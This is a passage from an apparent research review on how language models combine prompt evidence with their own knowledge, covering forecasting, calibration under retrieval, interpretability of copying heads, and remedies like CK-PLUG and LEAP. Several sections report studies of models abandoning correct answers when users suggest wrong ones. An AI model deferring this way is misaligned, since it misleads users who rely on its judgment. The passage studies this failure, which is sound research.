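Both models became more accurate, but the plain average was slightly more accurate still. The average is a demanding rival for a mathematical reason. If the two forecasts are $m$ and $h$ and the outcome is $o$, then

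$$\left(\frac{m+h}{2}-o\right)^2 = \frac{(m-o)^2+(h-o)^2}{2}-\frac{(m-h)^2}{4}$$

The average forecast therefore always scores better than the mean of the two separate scores, unless the forecasts are identical. Suppose the model says 70%, the humans say 40%, and the event doesn't happen. The separate scores are 0.49 and 0.16, with a mean of 0.325, while the average forecast of 55% scores 0.3025. A model that moved halfway to whatever number it was shown would get this benefit without judging how reliable that number was. So the improvement from 0.22 to 0.15 shows that the evidence was useful, but not whether Claude 2 weighed it well.

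The advantage of the plain average is uncertain because it is only 0.01 and the significance test treats 93 forecasts as independent, although they cover only 31 questions. The prompt also included the statement that single forecasters rarely beat the crowd, and the models probably shifted partly because of it.

Schoenegger and colleagues report that the models moved further when the human median was further from their own forecast, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.87. These correlations don't measure how much of the gap the models closed, since a model that always moved a tenth of the way and one that always moved nine tenths would both have a correlation of 1. The models also narrowed their ranges when the human median fell inside them, GPT-4 from 17.8 to 14.2 points on average and Claude 2 from 11.7 to 8.3. This greater certainty is justified if the crowd had independent information, but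 if the crowd and the model relied on the same facts, their agreement should have narrowed the ranges very little.

How far a model should move toward a crowd's forecast also depends on how much it knows that the crowd doesn't. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), the best combination gave the crowd four times the weight of a forecasting system built on language models. It improved the crowd's Brier score only from 0.149 to 0.146. With these weights, a model at 70% that learns of a crowd at 40% should move to 46%.

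Some human forecasts deserve less weight. In another part of their study, Schoenegger and colleagues found that the median of twelve models was about as accurate as an early tournament median, with Brier scores of 0.20 and 0.19. Yet *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found that groups of models did much worse than a prediction market, and attributes the difference to how the two kinds of human forecast are made. A tournament median of this kind combines separate guesses by generalists, whereas market traders bet repeatedly, often with expert knowledge, and respond to one another and to the news. If a prompt includes only "the crowd gives this 40%", it leaves out which kind of forecast this is, which should affect how far the model shifts its confidence.

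No one seems to have published a repeat of the before-and-after test on recent models, which forecast much better than GPT-4 and Claude 2 did. Better forecasters gain less from a crowd median, and a model that still moved its forecast halfway to the median could become less accurate, as the strong model does in the invented example above.

### Does confidence become more reliable?

Token probabilities rise steeply once a document is in the prompt. In ClashEval, Wu and colleagues found that the probabilities of the models' answers were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1 without a document, but clustered near 1 with one. The model can copy a phrase from the document, which makes the next token easy to predict whether or not the phrase is true. Most of the documents were false, so the high probabilities can't have reflected accuracy.

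When a model's confidence is near the maximum, its calibration depends mainly on how often the documents are right. Without a document, GPT-4o's average token probability was 67.5% and its accuracy was 46.7%, a gap of 21 points. Suppose its average probability with a document is 97% (an invented figure). If every document is correct, its accuracy is 94.1% and the gap shrinks to 3 points. If 60% are correct, its accuracy is about 63% and the gap grows to 34 points.

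So when 60% of the documents are right, adding them makes the answers more accurate but the model's confidence less reliable. On these assumptions, the documents improve accuracy if more than about 40% of them are right, but they narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy only if more than about 77% are. A study that reports only accuracy would not show this problem.

Useless text can raise confidence too. In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave two small open models questions with one passage that supported the correct answer, then added two passages of another kind. They measured confidence by the probabilities the models stated.

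| Added passages | Average confidence | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| On an unrelated subject | Rose | Worse |
| On the same subject, but without the answer | Rose | Worse |
| Supporting a wrong answer | About the same | Much worse |

An unrelated passage is equally likely to appear whether the answer is right or wrong, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it shouldn't change confidence. The rise in confidence is therefore clearly unjustified. Unrelated passages also made it harder to tell right answers from wrong ones by their confidence, and in both models this effect was larger than with passages on the same subject.

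The result for contradictory passages is harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues treat the unchanged confidence as overconfidence, since the model had just read conflicting evidence. But suppose two answers start out equally likely and each passage favours its answer 4 to 1. One passage for the correct answer gives it 80%. Two independent passages for the rival then make the odds 4 to 1 against the correct answer, so a Bayesian would switch answers and again report 80%. Average confidence would stay the same, and accuracy would collapse because the experimenters had made the majority of passages wrong every time. The models would be badly calibrated on this test even though each shift was justified by what they had read. But if the two rival passages came from the same source, they should count as one, and confidence should fall to 50%.

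Liu and colleagues also tested four small models with passages from an ordinary search of Wikipedia. The average expected calibration error was between 0.41 and 0.58, which is very poor, and the AUROC was between 0.55 and 0.68. Small models are often overconfident even without documents, so the search may not have caused the poor calibration.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* They tested models with about 7 billion parameters, Llama on English questions and Qwen on Chinese ones, and varied how many of the supplied documents were helpful. They measured confidence as the probability the model stated and as the share of 16 answers that agreed. The table gives Brier scores, so lower is better.

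| Model and measure | No documents | 10 unhelpful | 1 helpful, 9 unhelpful | 5 helpful, 5 unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, verbalised | 0.445 | 0.139 | 0.208 | 0.023 |
| Llama, agreement | 0.127 | 0.192 | 0.026 | 0.010 |
| Qwen, verbalised | 0.477 | 0.441 | 0.119 | 0.242 |
| Qwen, agreement | 0.250 | 0.261 | 0.078 | 0.150 |

Giving the models ten documents, one of them helpful, improved every score compared with giving them none. Zhou and colleagues describe this as much better calibration, but the Brier score also rewards accuracy. A perfectly calibrated model can score 0.25 if it is right half the time and 0.03 if it is right 97% of the time. The scores may have improved largely because the models could now find the answer.

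When the prompt contained only unhelpful documents, Llama's score got worse if confidence was measured by agreement between answers, but much better if it was measured by the probability the model stated. Zhou and colleagues rely mainly on agreement, which gave the best scores overall, and report that unhelpful documents made the models strongly overconfident, but the results for stated probabilities don't support this as a general rule.

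When given only unhelpful documents, the models often refused to answer questions that they could answer correctly without any documents. Zhou and colleagues left refusals out of the Brier scores, so the first two columns may cover different questions. If a model refuses the questions it is least confident about, its calibration on the rest can improve even as it becomes less useful. Asking for the probability of a fixed claim, as Jhang does, would make the comparison fairer, because a model that can answer 50% would probably refuse less often.

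## What happens inside the network when evidence meets stored knowledge?

Anyone who downloads an open model can read and change the numbers inside the network while it answers. Researchers have used this to follow an answer supplied in the prompt through the network to the output. Their experiments can distinguish whether the evidence erases what the model knew or only outweighs it, which can't be determined from the output alone.

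### Attention heads, feed-forward layers and interventions

Llama, Qwen and Gemma are transformers with a few dozen layers. For every token, the network keeps a long list of numbers, called its internal state, and each layer adds to it. Attention heads carry information between tokens. For example, just before the model answers, a head can fetch information about a figure from earlier in the prompt. Feed-forward layers process each token separately and seem to hold much of what the model learned in training. After the last layer, the network turns the final token's state into logits.

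The logit lens takes the network's last step, which converts its internal state into next-token probabilities, and applies it to the state after an earlier layer. This shows which answer is leading at that point. But reading a state can't show whether the network uses it, so researchers also change the state and check whether the answer changes. In patching, they run the model on two prompts and copy part of the internal state from one run into the other. In a knockout, they stop attention heads from reading a chosen token. In steering, they add a fixed list of numbers to the state to push it in a particular direction. If one of these interventions changes the answer and an equally large random change doesn't, the network probably uses that part of the state.

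### Copying heads and stored knowledge

Some attention heads mostly copy information from one token to another. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether these heads compete with the feed-forward layers when a model has a correct document but gives an answer that the document doesn't support. The tests used Llama-2-7B-chat, now an old model. For each head, they measured how closely the generated text matched the parts of the document the head attended to most. For each feed-forward layer, they used the logit lens to measure how much the layer changed next-token probabilities.

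Of the 1,024 heads, 1,006 had a higher average document score in faithful answers than in unfaithful ones. In unfaithful answers, the late feed-forward layers changed the probabilities more. Adding noise to the copying heads and amplifying the late feed-forward layers each affected the probability of faithful answers more than the same changes to other heads and layers did. The copying heads had often found the right passage, but the model then lost the information while writing the answer.

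*CoDA* (Shi, Xie and colleagues) describes a similar contest. In its analysis, faithful and unfaithful answers diverge in the middle-to-late layers, where attention to the document weakens. Jeripity Venkata points to earlier work that found some attention heads mainly retrieve stored facts while others mainly carry facts supplied in the prompt, so memory is not handled by the feed-forward layers alone. *FACTUM*, which studies false citations, also disputes that they come simply from relying too much on memory.

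### The route of a supplied answer

Kawada and Kellis traced wrong arithmetic answers through Llama-3.1-8B. When the prompt supplied no answer, the model's most common error was already its leading answer on 48.3% of the problems, while the correct answer led on 13.0%. When the prompt included that error, the error led on 97.7%.

Supplying the error raised its rank among possible next tokens by a factor of up to about 1,700, compared with supplying another wrong value. The correct answer's rank changed by a factor of 2.3 at most. On a logarithmic scale, the first change is nine times larger than the second, so the evidence mainly promotes the supplied answer and barely suppresses the correct one. (The correct answer can still lose a lot of probability, because the probabilities must add up to 1.)

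When the researchers cut the supplied value's path later in the network, support for the error fell towards its original level, so the evidence had outweighed the model's earlier preferences without erasing them. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the same is true of GPT-5.5, but it may be, since that model could still give its original answer when told to ignore a false sentence.

In Llama, the number's effect also depends on whether the prompt presents it as an answer to the problem. When the prompt attributed the same number to an unrelated problem, Llama's adoption rate fell from 86% to 33%, and the extra support for the number almost disappeared. This comparison is close to the anchoring control that the experiments with causal statistics lacked, and it suggests that Llama does more than repeat any number in the prompt. In Qwen, however, the unrelated number gained more support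 than the proposed answer.

Kawada and Kellis ran Llama on prompts with two different wrong values and patched states from one run into the other to find out where the supplied answer takes effect. Changing the state at the supplied value had the larger effect on the answer in the early layers, while changing the state at the position where the answer appears had the larger effect in the late layers. The two effects were equal at 79% of the network's depth in Llama, around layer 25 of 32, and at 81% in Qwen3-8B. Replacing the state at the answer position reversed Llama's preference on only 19% of the problems, so no single position explains the whole decision.

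Knockout experiments support the same route. Preventing later tokens from reading the supplied value in layers 20 to 28 cut the error's probability to about a quarter, while blocking a random word had almost no effect. Across seven models, blocking this reading in the layers between 62% and 88% of the depth removed 39% to 71% of the effect of supplying the value. On systems of equations, where the answer was 13 tokens long, it removed only 2.5% of the effect in Llama and 24% in Qwen, probably because the model could read the answer from copies later in the text.

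### Checking an answer and using it

Other models besides Qwen3-32B also adopted solutions to logic puzzles that they had rejected when asked to check them. Kawada and Kellis used two separate kinds of trial. In one, the prompt supplied an invalid solution and asked the model to solve the puzzle. In the other, the prompt asked the model only to judge whether the same solution was valid. The table shows one model from each of the four families tested.

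| Model | Rejected, with working | Rejected, one-word verdict | Adopted after rejecting with working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.3% | 2.5% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 100% | 72.8% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 100% | 40.0% | 100% |
| Ministral-14B | 99.5% | 0.3% | 93.0% |

All twelve models adopted between 93% and 100% of the solutions they had rejected when they wrote out their working. But they may not have identified these solutions as wrong when they adopted them, because without working, ten of the twelve did no better than chance at telling valid solutions from invalid ones. Gemma-4-31B's 72.8% reflects only how often it answered "invalid". A model that answers the puzzle immediately probably hasn't checked the solution, so the result mostly shows that models don't check a supplied answer unless asked.

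The test with working also contained no valid solutions, so a model that called everything invalid would have scored 100%. But a separate test on the individual conditions a solution must satisfy suggests that most of the models could check solutions. Finding one is much harder, and Ministral-3B solved only 2.6% of the puzzles unaided. A model that can't find a solution has little to offer except the one in the prompt. A fairer test would let the model answer that the supplied solution is wrong and that it has no other.

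The gap also appeared in physics and biology problems. In 34 of 42 combinations of model and task, the model adopted answers it had rejected at a rate within one percentage point of its rate for all wrong answers, so its verdict barely predicted what it would do. The exception was a task on DNA strands, where the model could check an answer letter by letter and correctly rejecting it did reduce adoption. Longer working also seemed to help Gemma-4-31B on circuit and gene-sequence problems. It adopted 93% of wrong answers when it replied briefly, 45% in the third of trials with the shortest working and 21% in the third with the longest.

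On arithmetic, the verdict had some influence. For each one-point rise in the log-odds of a "valid" verdict, the shift towards a user-supplied value grew by 0.23 to 0.57. It would grow by 1 in a model that made full use of a reliable, independent check.

A network can also contain the result of a check without using it. The last digit of 4 × 28 + 15 must be 7, so a model can reject 138 without doing the whole sum. A simple classifier that read the model's internal state could tell whether a supplied value had the right last digit, with 84% accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B and 75% in Gemma-4-E4B. Steering along the classifier's direction raised the rate at which Gemma adopted supplied values from 37% to 53% but had no clear effect on Llama's rate. Llama doesn't seem to use the part of its state that the classifier read, though it may use the last digit through some other part.

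### Why a stated verdict is weak evidence

Kawada and Kellis asked Llama-3.1-8B whether the supplied value was correct, both before and after it answered each of 60 arithmetic problems. Before answering, it judged the value correct on 58 problems, but it adopted the value on only 28. After answering, it judged the value correct on 29. The researchers then replaced part of the model's internal state so that it never adopted the value, and after answering, it judged the value incorrect on all 60.

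Llama's later verdict evidently depended on its answer. The simplest explanation is that Llama compared the supplied value with the answer it had just written. So asking a model afterwards whether it believed a document may reveal little about why it followed the document.

In the same experiment, the researchers divided the internal state into a part that they could translate into words and a remainder. Replacing only the translatable part changed none of the answers in Llama or Qwen3-8B. Replacing only the remainder cut adoption from 47% to zero in Llama and from 42% to 25% in Qwen. This suggests that the decision doesn't depend on the translatable part. But when they divided Llama's state by another method, replacing either part could change the answer, so the separation depends on the method.

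### Deference and useful updating share weights

Shapira and colleagues looked for the weights, the numbers learned in training, that make a model give in to a user. They collected 512 cases each for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B in which the model had dropped a correct answer after the user suggested a wrong one or expressed doubt. For every eligible weight $w$, they estimated how much setting it to zero would raise the loss $\ell$, which is higher when a response is less probable:

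$$\text{change in loss} \approx -w\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}$$

A large positive score means removing the weight should make the deferential response less likely. The researchers protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions, then set the 1,000 highest-scoring remaining weights to zero, about one weight in ten million.

On new questions with the same wording, the user changed Llama's answer 38% of the time, down from 57%, and Qwen's 29% of the time, down from 51%. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size and location had almost no effect. The models mostly kept their general abilities, although Qwen's score on one broad knowledge test fell from 67.9% to 64.3%.

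The selection used no examples of reliable sources or correct suggestions, but removing the weights reduced the models' response to both. The table gives the average shift in log-odds towards the suggested answer.

| Suggestion | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer from a user | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| Wrong answer from a reliable source | 6.49 | 3.88 | 24.97 | 15.91 |
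| Right answer from a user | 5.91 | 2.95 | 19.06 | 13.29 |
| Right answer from a reliable source | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

In Llama, the intervention reduced the shift towards a user's wrong answer by 35% and the shift towards a reliable source's correction by 53%, so it weakened useful updating more than the deference it targeted. In Qwen, the reductions were 42% and 25%, which is a better result but still a substantial loss of useful updating.

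Shapira and colleagues then repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources. About a third of the 1,000 weights were the same as before, whereas chance would produce practically no overlap. Repeating the original selection with new examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, so the two behaviours depend only partly on the same weights.

The role of the shared weights is less clear. In Llama, removing them reduced the response to a statement that only cast doubt on the model's own answer by just 11% to 17%, but reduced the response to a named answer much more. The weights may therefore mainly help the network promote an answer that appears in the prompt, much as copying heads do. This explanation fits Qwen less well, because its response to doubt fell by 34% to 41%.

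### Measuring belief inside the network

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, measured how sources and assertions change a model's internal state as it reasons. They copied states into a separate run of the same model, had it describe what the states contained, and counted how often each rival answer appeared. The score in the table is the frequency of the model's original answer minus that of the false one, so a negative score means the false answer appeared more often.

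| Text in the prompt | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| False answer mentioned in a neutral sentence | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| False answer asserted | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| Assertion from an unreliable source | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| Assertion from a reliable source | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| Assertion, with an instruction to trust the model's own knowledge | −0.01 | 0.26 |
| Assertion, with an instruction to trust the user | −0.49 | 0.12 |

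Asserting the false answer changed the score far more than just mentioning it, so the score depends on more than which words are in the prompt. Naming a reliable source for the assertion added very little. Telling the model to trust its own knowledge restored only part of the original score, which suggests that the false answer stays active even when the prompt gives the model a reason to ignore it.

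Calling this measure "belief" overstates what it shows, because a model that reasons about why New York is not the capital of France also has to represent New York. The researchers therefore strengthened the state for the answer the model had not chosen, and the logits moved towards that answer in 67% to 85% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. This supports a causal role for the state, but they counted even a small shift as a success, whether or not the model's answer changed.

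Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested whether evidence and steering add up in log-odds, as a prior and evidence do under Bayes' rule. They gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of answers that fit a certain personality and measured the token probability that its next answer would fit too. Their formula is

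$$\text{log-odds} = b + a\,m + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

where $b$ is the starting point, $m$ is the strength of the steering, $N$ is the number of examples, and $a$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ are fitted constants. A positive $\alpha$ means that each new example adds less than the one before.

Suppose $b$ is −6, $\gamma$ is 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The probability is 0.2% with no examples, 12% with 16, 50% with 36 and 88% with 64. Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds reduces the number of examples needed to reach 50% from 36 to 16. A steady increase in log-odds can therefore look like a sudden shift when measured as a probability.

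Across five personality datasets, the formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with Llama's probabilities on data left out of the fit. But these were averages over many prompts, and adopting a personality is different from judging a fact. The formula also fits a single starting point for each personality, so it can't show whether a model gives its prior full weight. Kawada and Kellis found that a model did not do this on arithmetic.

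### Which models the findings cover

All these internal results come from open models with at most 70 billion parameters, and many from much smaller ones.

| Finding | Models tested |
|---|---|
| Models adopt answers that they reject when asked to check | Twelve models from four families, 3 to 70 billion parameters |
| Blocking attention to the supplied value in late layers reduces its effect | Seven models |
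| The supplied answer takes effect at about 80% of the depth | Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B |
| Promotion is nine times larger than suppression | Llama-3.1-8B |
| The later verdict follows the answer | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Deference and useful updating share weights | Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B |
| Copying heads compete with feed-forward layers | Llama-2-7B |
| Sources and assertions change the internal measure of belief | Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B |
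| Examples and steering add up in log-odds | Mainly Llama-3.1-8B, with checks on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B |

The gap between checking an answer and using the result is the best-replicated of these findings, but it may also be the most likely to shrink in models that reason at length. Once a model has written that a supplied answer fails a check, its attention heads can attend to that sentence when it produces the final answer. Gemma-4-31B's results are consistent with this, but the length of its reasoning varied naturally, so harder problems or other differences between trials could also have affected the results. A direct test would insert a correct or incorrect written check into the model's reasoning and measure how much its confidence in the supplied answer changes.

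## What makes a model use supplied evidence better?

It is hard to make a model reject more false evidence without also making it reject correct evidence. Rejecting false evidence alone is easy, since a model that ignored every document would never adopt a false claim from one. Each remedy should therefore be scored separately on false and correct evidence, and its value depends on how often the evidence is false.

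### Comparing the two answers

Wu and colleagues used ClashEval, their set of questions with altered documents, to test a simple way of choosing between a model's answers with and without a document. The model answers each question both ways. A program then averages the token probabilities within each answer and keeps the answer with the higher average.

One of their questions asks for the Olympic record in the men's 100 metres, which is 9.63 seconds. Suppose a model gives this answer from memory with an average token probability of 85%. The document gives 11.56 seconds instead, and with it in the prompt the model answers 11.56 with a probability of 95%. (These probabilities are invented.) The program keeps the wrong answer because its probability is higher.

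But a model that copies from a document nearly always gives its answer a probability close to 100%, so 95% is low for such an answer. A second version of the method therefore compares percentiles. If 85% is higher than the probabilities of 80% of the model's answers from memory, and 95% is higher than those of only 30% of its answers with a document, the program keeps the answer from memory, 9.63.

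The table shows the results without correction, with raw probabilities and with percentiles, in that order.

| Model | Correct | Followed a wrong document | Kept its own wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.5% → 69.3% → 75.4% | 30.4% → 19.4% → 10.7% | 2.1% → 4.3% → 8.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.9% → 59.6% → 70.1% | 31.3% → 25.3% → 11.0% | 2.8% → 5.6% → 14.7% |
| Llama-3 | 50.0% → 55.6% → 64.9% | 26.4% → 23.5% → 11.1% | 2.1% → 4.6% → 18.8% |

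Making the models keep their own answers more often doesn't fully explain the gain. When Wu and colleagues switched answers back at random until the models kept their own wrong answer 8.5% of the time, accuracy was only 57.5%.

However, these percentages give equal weight to cases where only the model was right and cases where only the document was right. GPT-4o's 61.5%, for example, is the average of 32.7% accuracy in the first group and 90.3% in the second. The percentile method raises the first figure to about 73% but lowers the second to about 78%, so it improves overall accuracy only if the document is wrong in more than about a quarter of these disagreements. A good reference work is probably wrong less often than that, so the method would probably make the answers worse.

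The percentile method will also tend to choose the model's own answer about half the time, however reliable the documents are, because it ranks each answer only against others of the same kind. And it relies on the model's confidence in its own answers, which may be why it did the most harm with Llama-3, the most overconfident of the three models.

### Changing the probabilities during writing

*Parameters vs. Context* (2025) presents CK-PLUG, a method that intervenes at each token. It computes the next-token probabilities with and without the document and compares their entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

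$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability and 1 when two tokens have half each. If the document raises the entropy, CK-PLUG treats this as a sign of conflict and gives each leading token $x$ a new score, which softmax turns into a probability:

$$\text{score}(x) = \alpha \log q(x) + (1-\alpha)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

Here $q$ is the token's probability without the document and $p$ is its probability with it. The first term is the model's prior and the second is the shift the document caused. At $\alpha = 1$ the document has no influence on these tokens. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the score is half $\log p(x)$, so the tokens rank in the same order as under $p$. At $\alpha = 0$ only the shift counts.

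On questions with name-swapped documents, Llama-3-8B's memorisation ratio was 43.5% without the method, 9.9% at $\alpha = 0$ and 71.9% at $\alpha = 1$. Changing $\alpha$ therefore changes how much the model relies on its memory, but someone has to choose the value. The automatic mode instead sets $\alpha$ to the entropy with the document divided by the sum of the entropies with and without it. Since the method acts only when the document has raised the entropy, this value is always above 0.5, which favours the model's memory. Across four models and four tasks with short factual answers, the automatic mode beat ordinary retrieval in 12 of 16 cases, by 0.3 to 6.4 points, and did slightly worse in the other 4.

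A moderate preference for memory may be what these models need, since the models in the arithmetic experiments gave their priors too little weight. For a model with a prior weight of $w$, the prior and the push from the evidence count equally in the score, as Bayes' rule requires, when

$$\alpha = \frac{2-w}{3-w}$$

For a prior weight of 0.4, this is about 0.62. The score also shrinks both parts by the same factor, so it would need rescaling to give correct probabilities. Nobody seems to have tried choosing $\alpha$ this way.

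The method is weakest at detecting conflicts. A model that confidently copies a false answer, as those in ClashEval often did, has low entropy and may never trigger the correction. The method also needs two computations per token and access to the full set of probabilities, so it can't be used with most of the best models.

### Prompts that bring out the conflict

A prompt can ask for the comparison in words instead, which works with any model. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, had models write five things:

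1. the answer that the document implies
2. the model's own answer
3. whether the two conflict
4. the premise that causes the conflict, and whether it contradicts established facts
5. the final answer

This prompt raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 63.0% to 78.1% when the documents were false, but lowered it from 84.9% to 67.2% when they were correct. It also took about three times as much computation. At these rates, the prompt improves overall accuracy only if more than about 54% of the documents are false. Few collections contain that many false documents, although a deliberate attack could produce one that does. In a test where the only document stated a popular misconception, the prompt raised accuracy from 15% to 62%.

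Surprisingly, the five-step prompt did better with false documents than with correct ones. The paper suggests that the altered documents still contained clues to the right answer, and that the scoring may have credited hedged answers. These could explain the high score with false documents, but not the low score with correct ones. The low score may be because a model told to look for conflicts sometimes reports one that doesn't exist.

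A single instruction to use the document unless it conflicted with established facts reached 73.5% on the false documents, which achieved about 70% of the gain from the full five steps. The extra steps helped mainly with swapped names and logical contradictions, and made little difference with changed dates or distracting text. To reduce computation, another version used a separate check to decide which questions needed the five steps, but it did only about one point better than choosing them at random would have.

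The model writes its "own" answer after seeing the document, so that answer may not reflect its prior knowledge. The steps it writes also don't always determine its final answer. When the researchers inserted a line claiming that there was no conflict and the model would trust the document, Gemini's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 28.0%. The same line changed accuracy very little in three Claude models from the 4.5 and 4.6 generations. Gemini may have partly followed the line as an instruction. It is unclear how the prompt produced gains of 2 to 5 points for Claude.

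Telling a model to be Bayesian has mixed results. In the experiments with news sites, Ashkinaze and colleagues tried a prompt that described updating as the best combination of prior and new evidence, weighted by the source's reliability. The models then distinguished better between reliable and unreliable sites, but changed their estimates too much and abandoned more correct answers. Telling them instead to check first whether their original answer was correct helped them keep correct answers. Each instruction seems to improve the behaviour it mentions without making the model calculate anything.

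### Combining the evidence outside the model

If models are bad at combining evidence with a prior, a program can do that part while the model judges each piece of evidence, as in *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The prior comes from historical data if there are any, and otherwise usually from asking the model without showing it any evidence. The model then reads each document in a separate call, labels how strongly the document supports or opposes each outcome, and identifies its original source. The program converts the labels to likelihoods, keeps one document from each source and applies Bayes' rule.

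Suppose the question is whether a parliament will pass a bill this year, and the prior is 30%, or odds of 0.43. The model judges that two news reports each favour passage by 4 to 1 and that a third counts against it by 2 to 1. The first two rely on the same press release, so the program keeps only one of them. The odds become 0.43 × 4 × 0.5 = 0.86, or a probability of 46%. Counting the press release twice would have given 77%. The program can also show users how much a document mattered by repeating the calculation without it. Without the press release, the probability is 18%.

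Given the same evidence, LEAP did better on most measures of accuracy and calibration than a single prompt containing all the documents. It still did better when both methods had the same access to the prior and the same computing budget.

This approach should help most when the prompt would contain many separate pieces of evidence and the model can judge each one reasonably well. It avoids faults that earlier experiments found in models that combined the evidence themselves. The prior automatically gets its full weight, document order makes no difference, and repeating a claim adds nothing if the model recognises the common source.

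Poor likelihoods lead to a poor result because their errors multiply when the program combines them. Suppose five independent reports each favour a claim by 1.5 to 1. Starting from 50%, the correct probability is 88%. If the model assigns each report a ratio of 3 to 1 instead, the program calculates 99.6%. A model that gives only a final probability might have given 90%, without good reason, and been closer. This fits the finding by Chen and colleagues, in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, that rough rules of thumb are often more accurate than exact calculation from a model's own probabilities.

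LEAP has some protection against this. It prompts for labels instead of numbers, which should prevent the infinite likelihood ratios that GPT-4o and Claude often produced in another study. It can also repeat the prompt for a document several times and reduce that document's influence if the answers disagree. But judging documents separately can miss that one document may change the meaning of another, as when a journal retracts a trial. Filbry and colleagues found that stronger models gave mostly coherent probabilities within one conversation but often incoherent ones across separate conversations, and LEAP depends on separate calls.

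Recent models that reason before answering can apply Bayes' rule themselves, so they have less need for a separate program when the prompt already states all the likelihoods. LEAP is mainly useful for ordinary evidence, where someone has to estimate the likelihoods, but the likelihoods are also least reliable there.

### Training

Training could correct the fault itself. In what Qiu and colleagues (2026) call Bayesian teaching, a model learns to imitate a Bayesian reasoner. One advantage is that the reasoner's probabilities are less noisy than outcomes. In the drug example with a 50% prior, the reasoner always answers 80% after a positive trial, while each outcome shows only whether one drug works. Among 100 drugs with positive trials, the share that work would typically differ from 80% by about 4 points, so a model that learns from outcomes needs many examples to find the right probability.

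The disadvantage is that a Bayesian reasoner needs known likelihoods, which are usually available only in artificial problems. A model could learn to combine stated probabilities perfectly and still misjudge how strong the evidence from a newspaper report is. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) makes much the same point in its title.

Another option is to use reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs, to teach it when to change its mind. *A Benchmark and Layered Evaluation Protocol for Evidence-Grounded Shared Belief Updating* (2026) describes a test called BeliefTrack, which scores update, preservation and isolation as evidence arrives. Roughly, a model should revise a belief when the evidence calls for it, keep it when the evidence doesn't, and not let evidence about one matter change its view of another.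 Training would need to reward all three, because a model rewarded only for preservation would never change its answer, and one rewarded only for updating would accept any new claim.

### Less deference, less updating

The main objection to many of these remedies is that they may make a model less responsive to all evidence, good or bad. In tests by Shapira and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of a user's suggestions and 27% of a trustworthy source's, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Opus 5 would score far better than Sonnet 5 on a test that measured only deference to users. But half of the suggestions were right, so Opus 5 rejected at least 46% of the trustworthy source's corrections, and Sonnet 5 accepted at least 96% of that source's wrong answers. Accepting them may have been reasonable, since a model can only go by how reliable a source appears. So neither model is clearly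 better at using evidence.

Differences between models could reflect how sure each one was of its first answer, so Shapira and colleagues also tested remedies for deference within the same model. They used system prompts that warned only against deferring to the user and, in two small open models, changes to the internal state. The remedies also reduced the influence of trustworthy sources, and this reduction correlated with the reduction in deference at 0.87 in the four recent models and 0.90 in the open ones. These correlations don't show how much useful updating a remedy removes, because the drop in trustworthy sources' influence could be consistently much smaller than the drop in deference. In the experiment that removed weights from Llama, however, the response to a reliable source's corrections fell even more than the deference it targeted.

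This trade-off is not inevitable, though. In ClashEval, Claude Opus accepted correct documents as often as GPT-4o did, but wrong ones only half as often. The percentile correction also did far better than random switching. In both cases, the model had some information about which answer was right, either from the plausibility of the document's claim or from its own confidence. A warning not to defer to users adds no such information, which probably explains why it mostly makes a model less likely to change its answer.

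### A procedure for checking a prompt

Since no remedy works everywhere, anyone who puts statistics into prompts should test the particular prompt and model. Takayama and colleagues warn against using their own method as a black box. They recommend testing what the model knows about the field, running simulations on links that experts are sure about, and having experts read the model's written assessments as well as its final answers.

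The method starts with a claim that has a direction, such as "higher age raises HbA1c". The original question asked about an effect in either direction, but with a directional claim, reversing the sign should reverse the shift in the model's confidence. The model then receives four versions of the same template.

| Version | Number in the prompt | Expected result if the model uses the statistic |
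|---|---|---|
| No statistic | "xx" in place of the coefficient | Prior confidence |
| Statistic | 0.30 | Higher |
| Reversed sign | −0.30 | Lower |
| Irrelevant number | 0.30, for a link in an unrelated dataset | Same as with no statistic |

If confidence rises equally with 0.30 and −0.30, the model is responding to the presence of a statistic and not to its meaning. If confidence rises with the irrelevant number, at least part of the shift is anchoring. The model's confidence in a claim it considers impossible probably won't shift in any version, so the test must include some claims the model is unsure about.

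Each version needs about 20 runs of the whole chain, with a new assessment every time. With that many runs and noise like GPT-4's, a difference of more than about 0.16 between two averages is unlikely to be due to chance. If a model doesn't provide token probabilities, the user has to count "yes" answers instead, and this threshold can be as high as 0.3.

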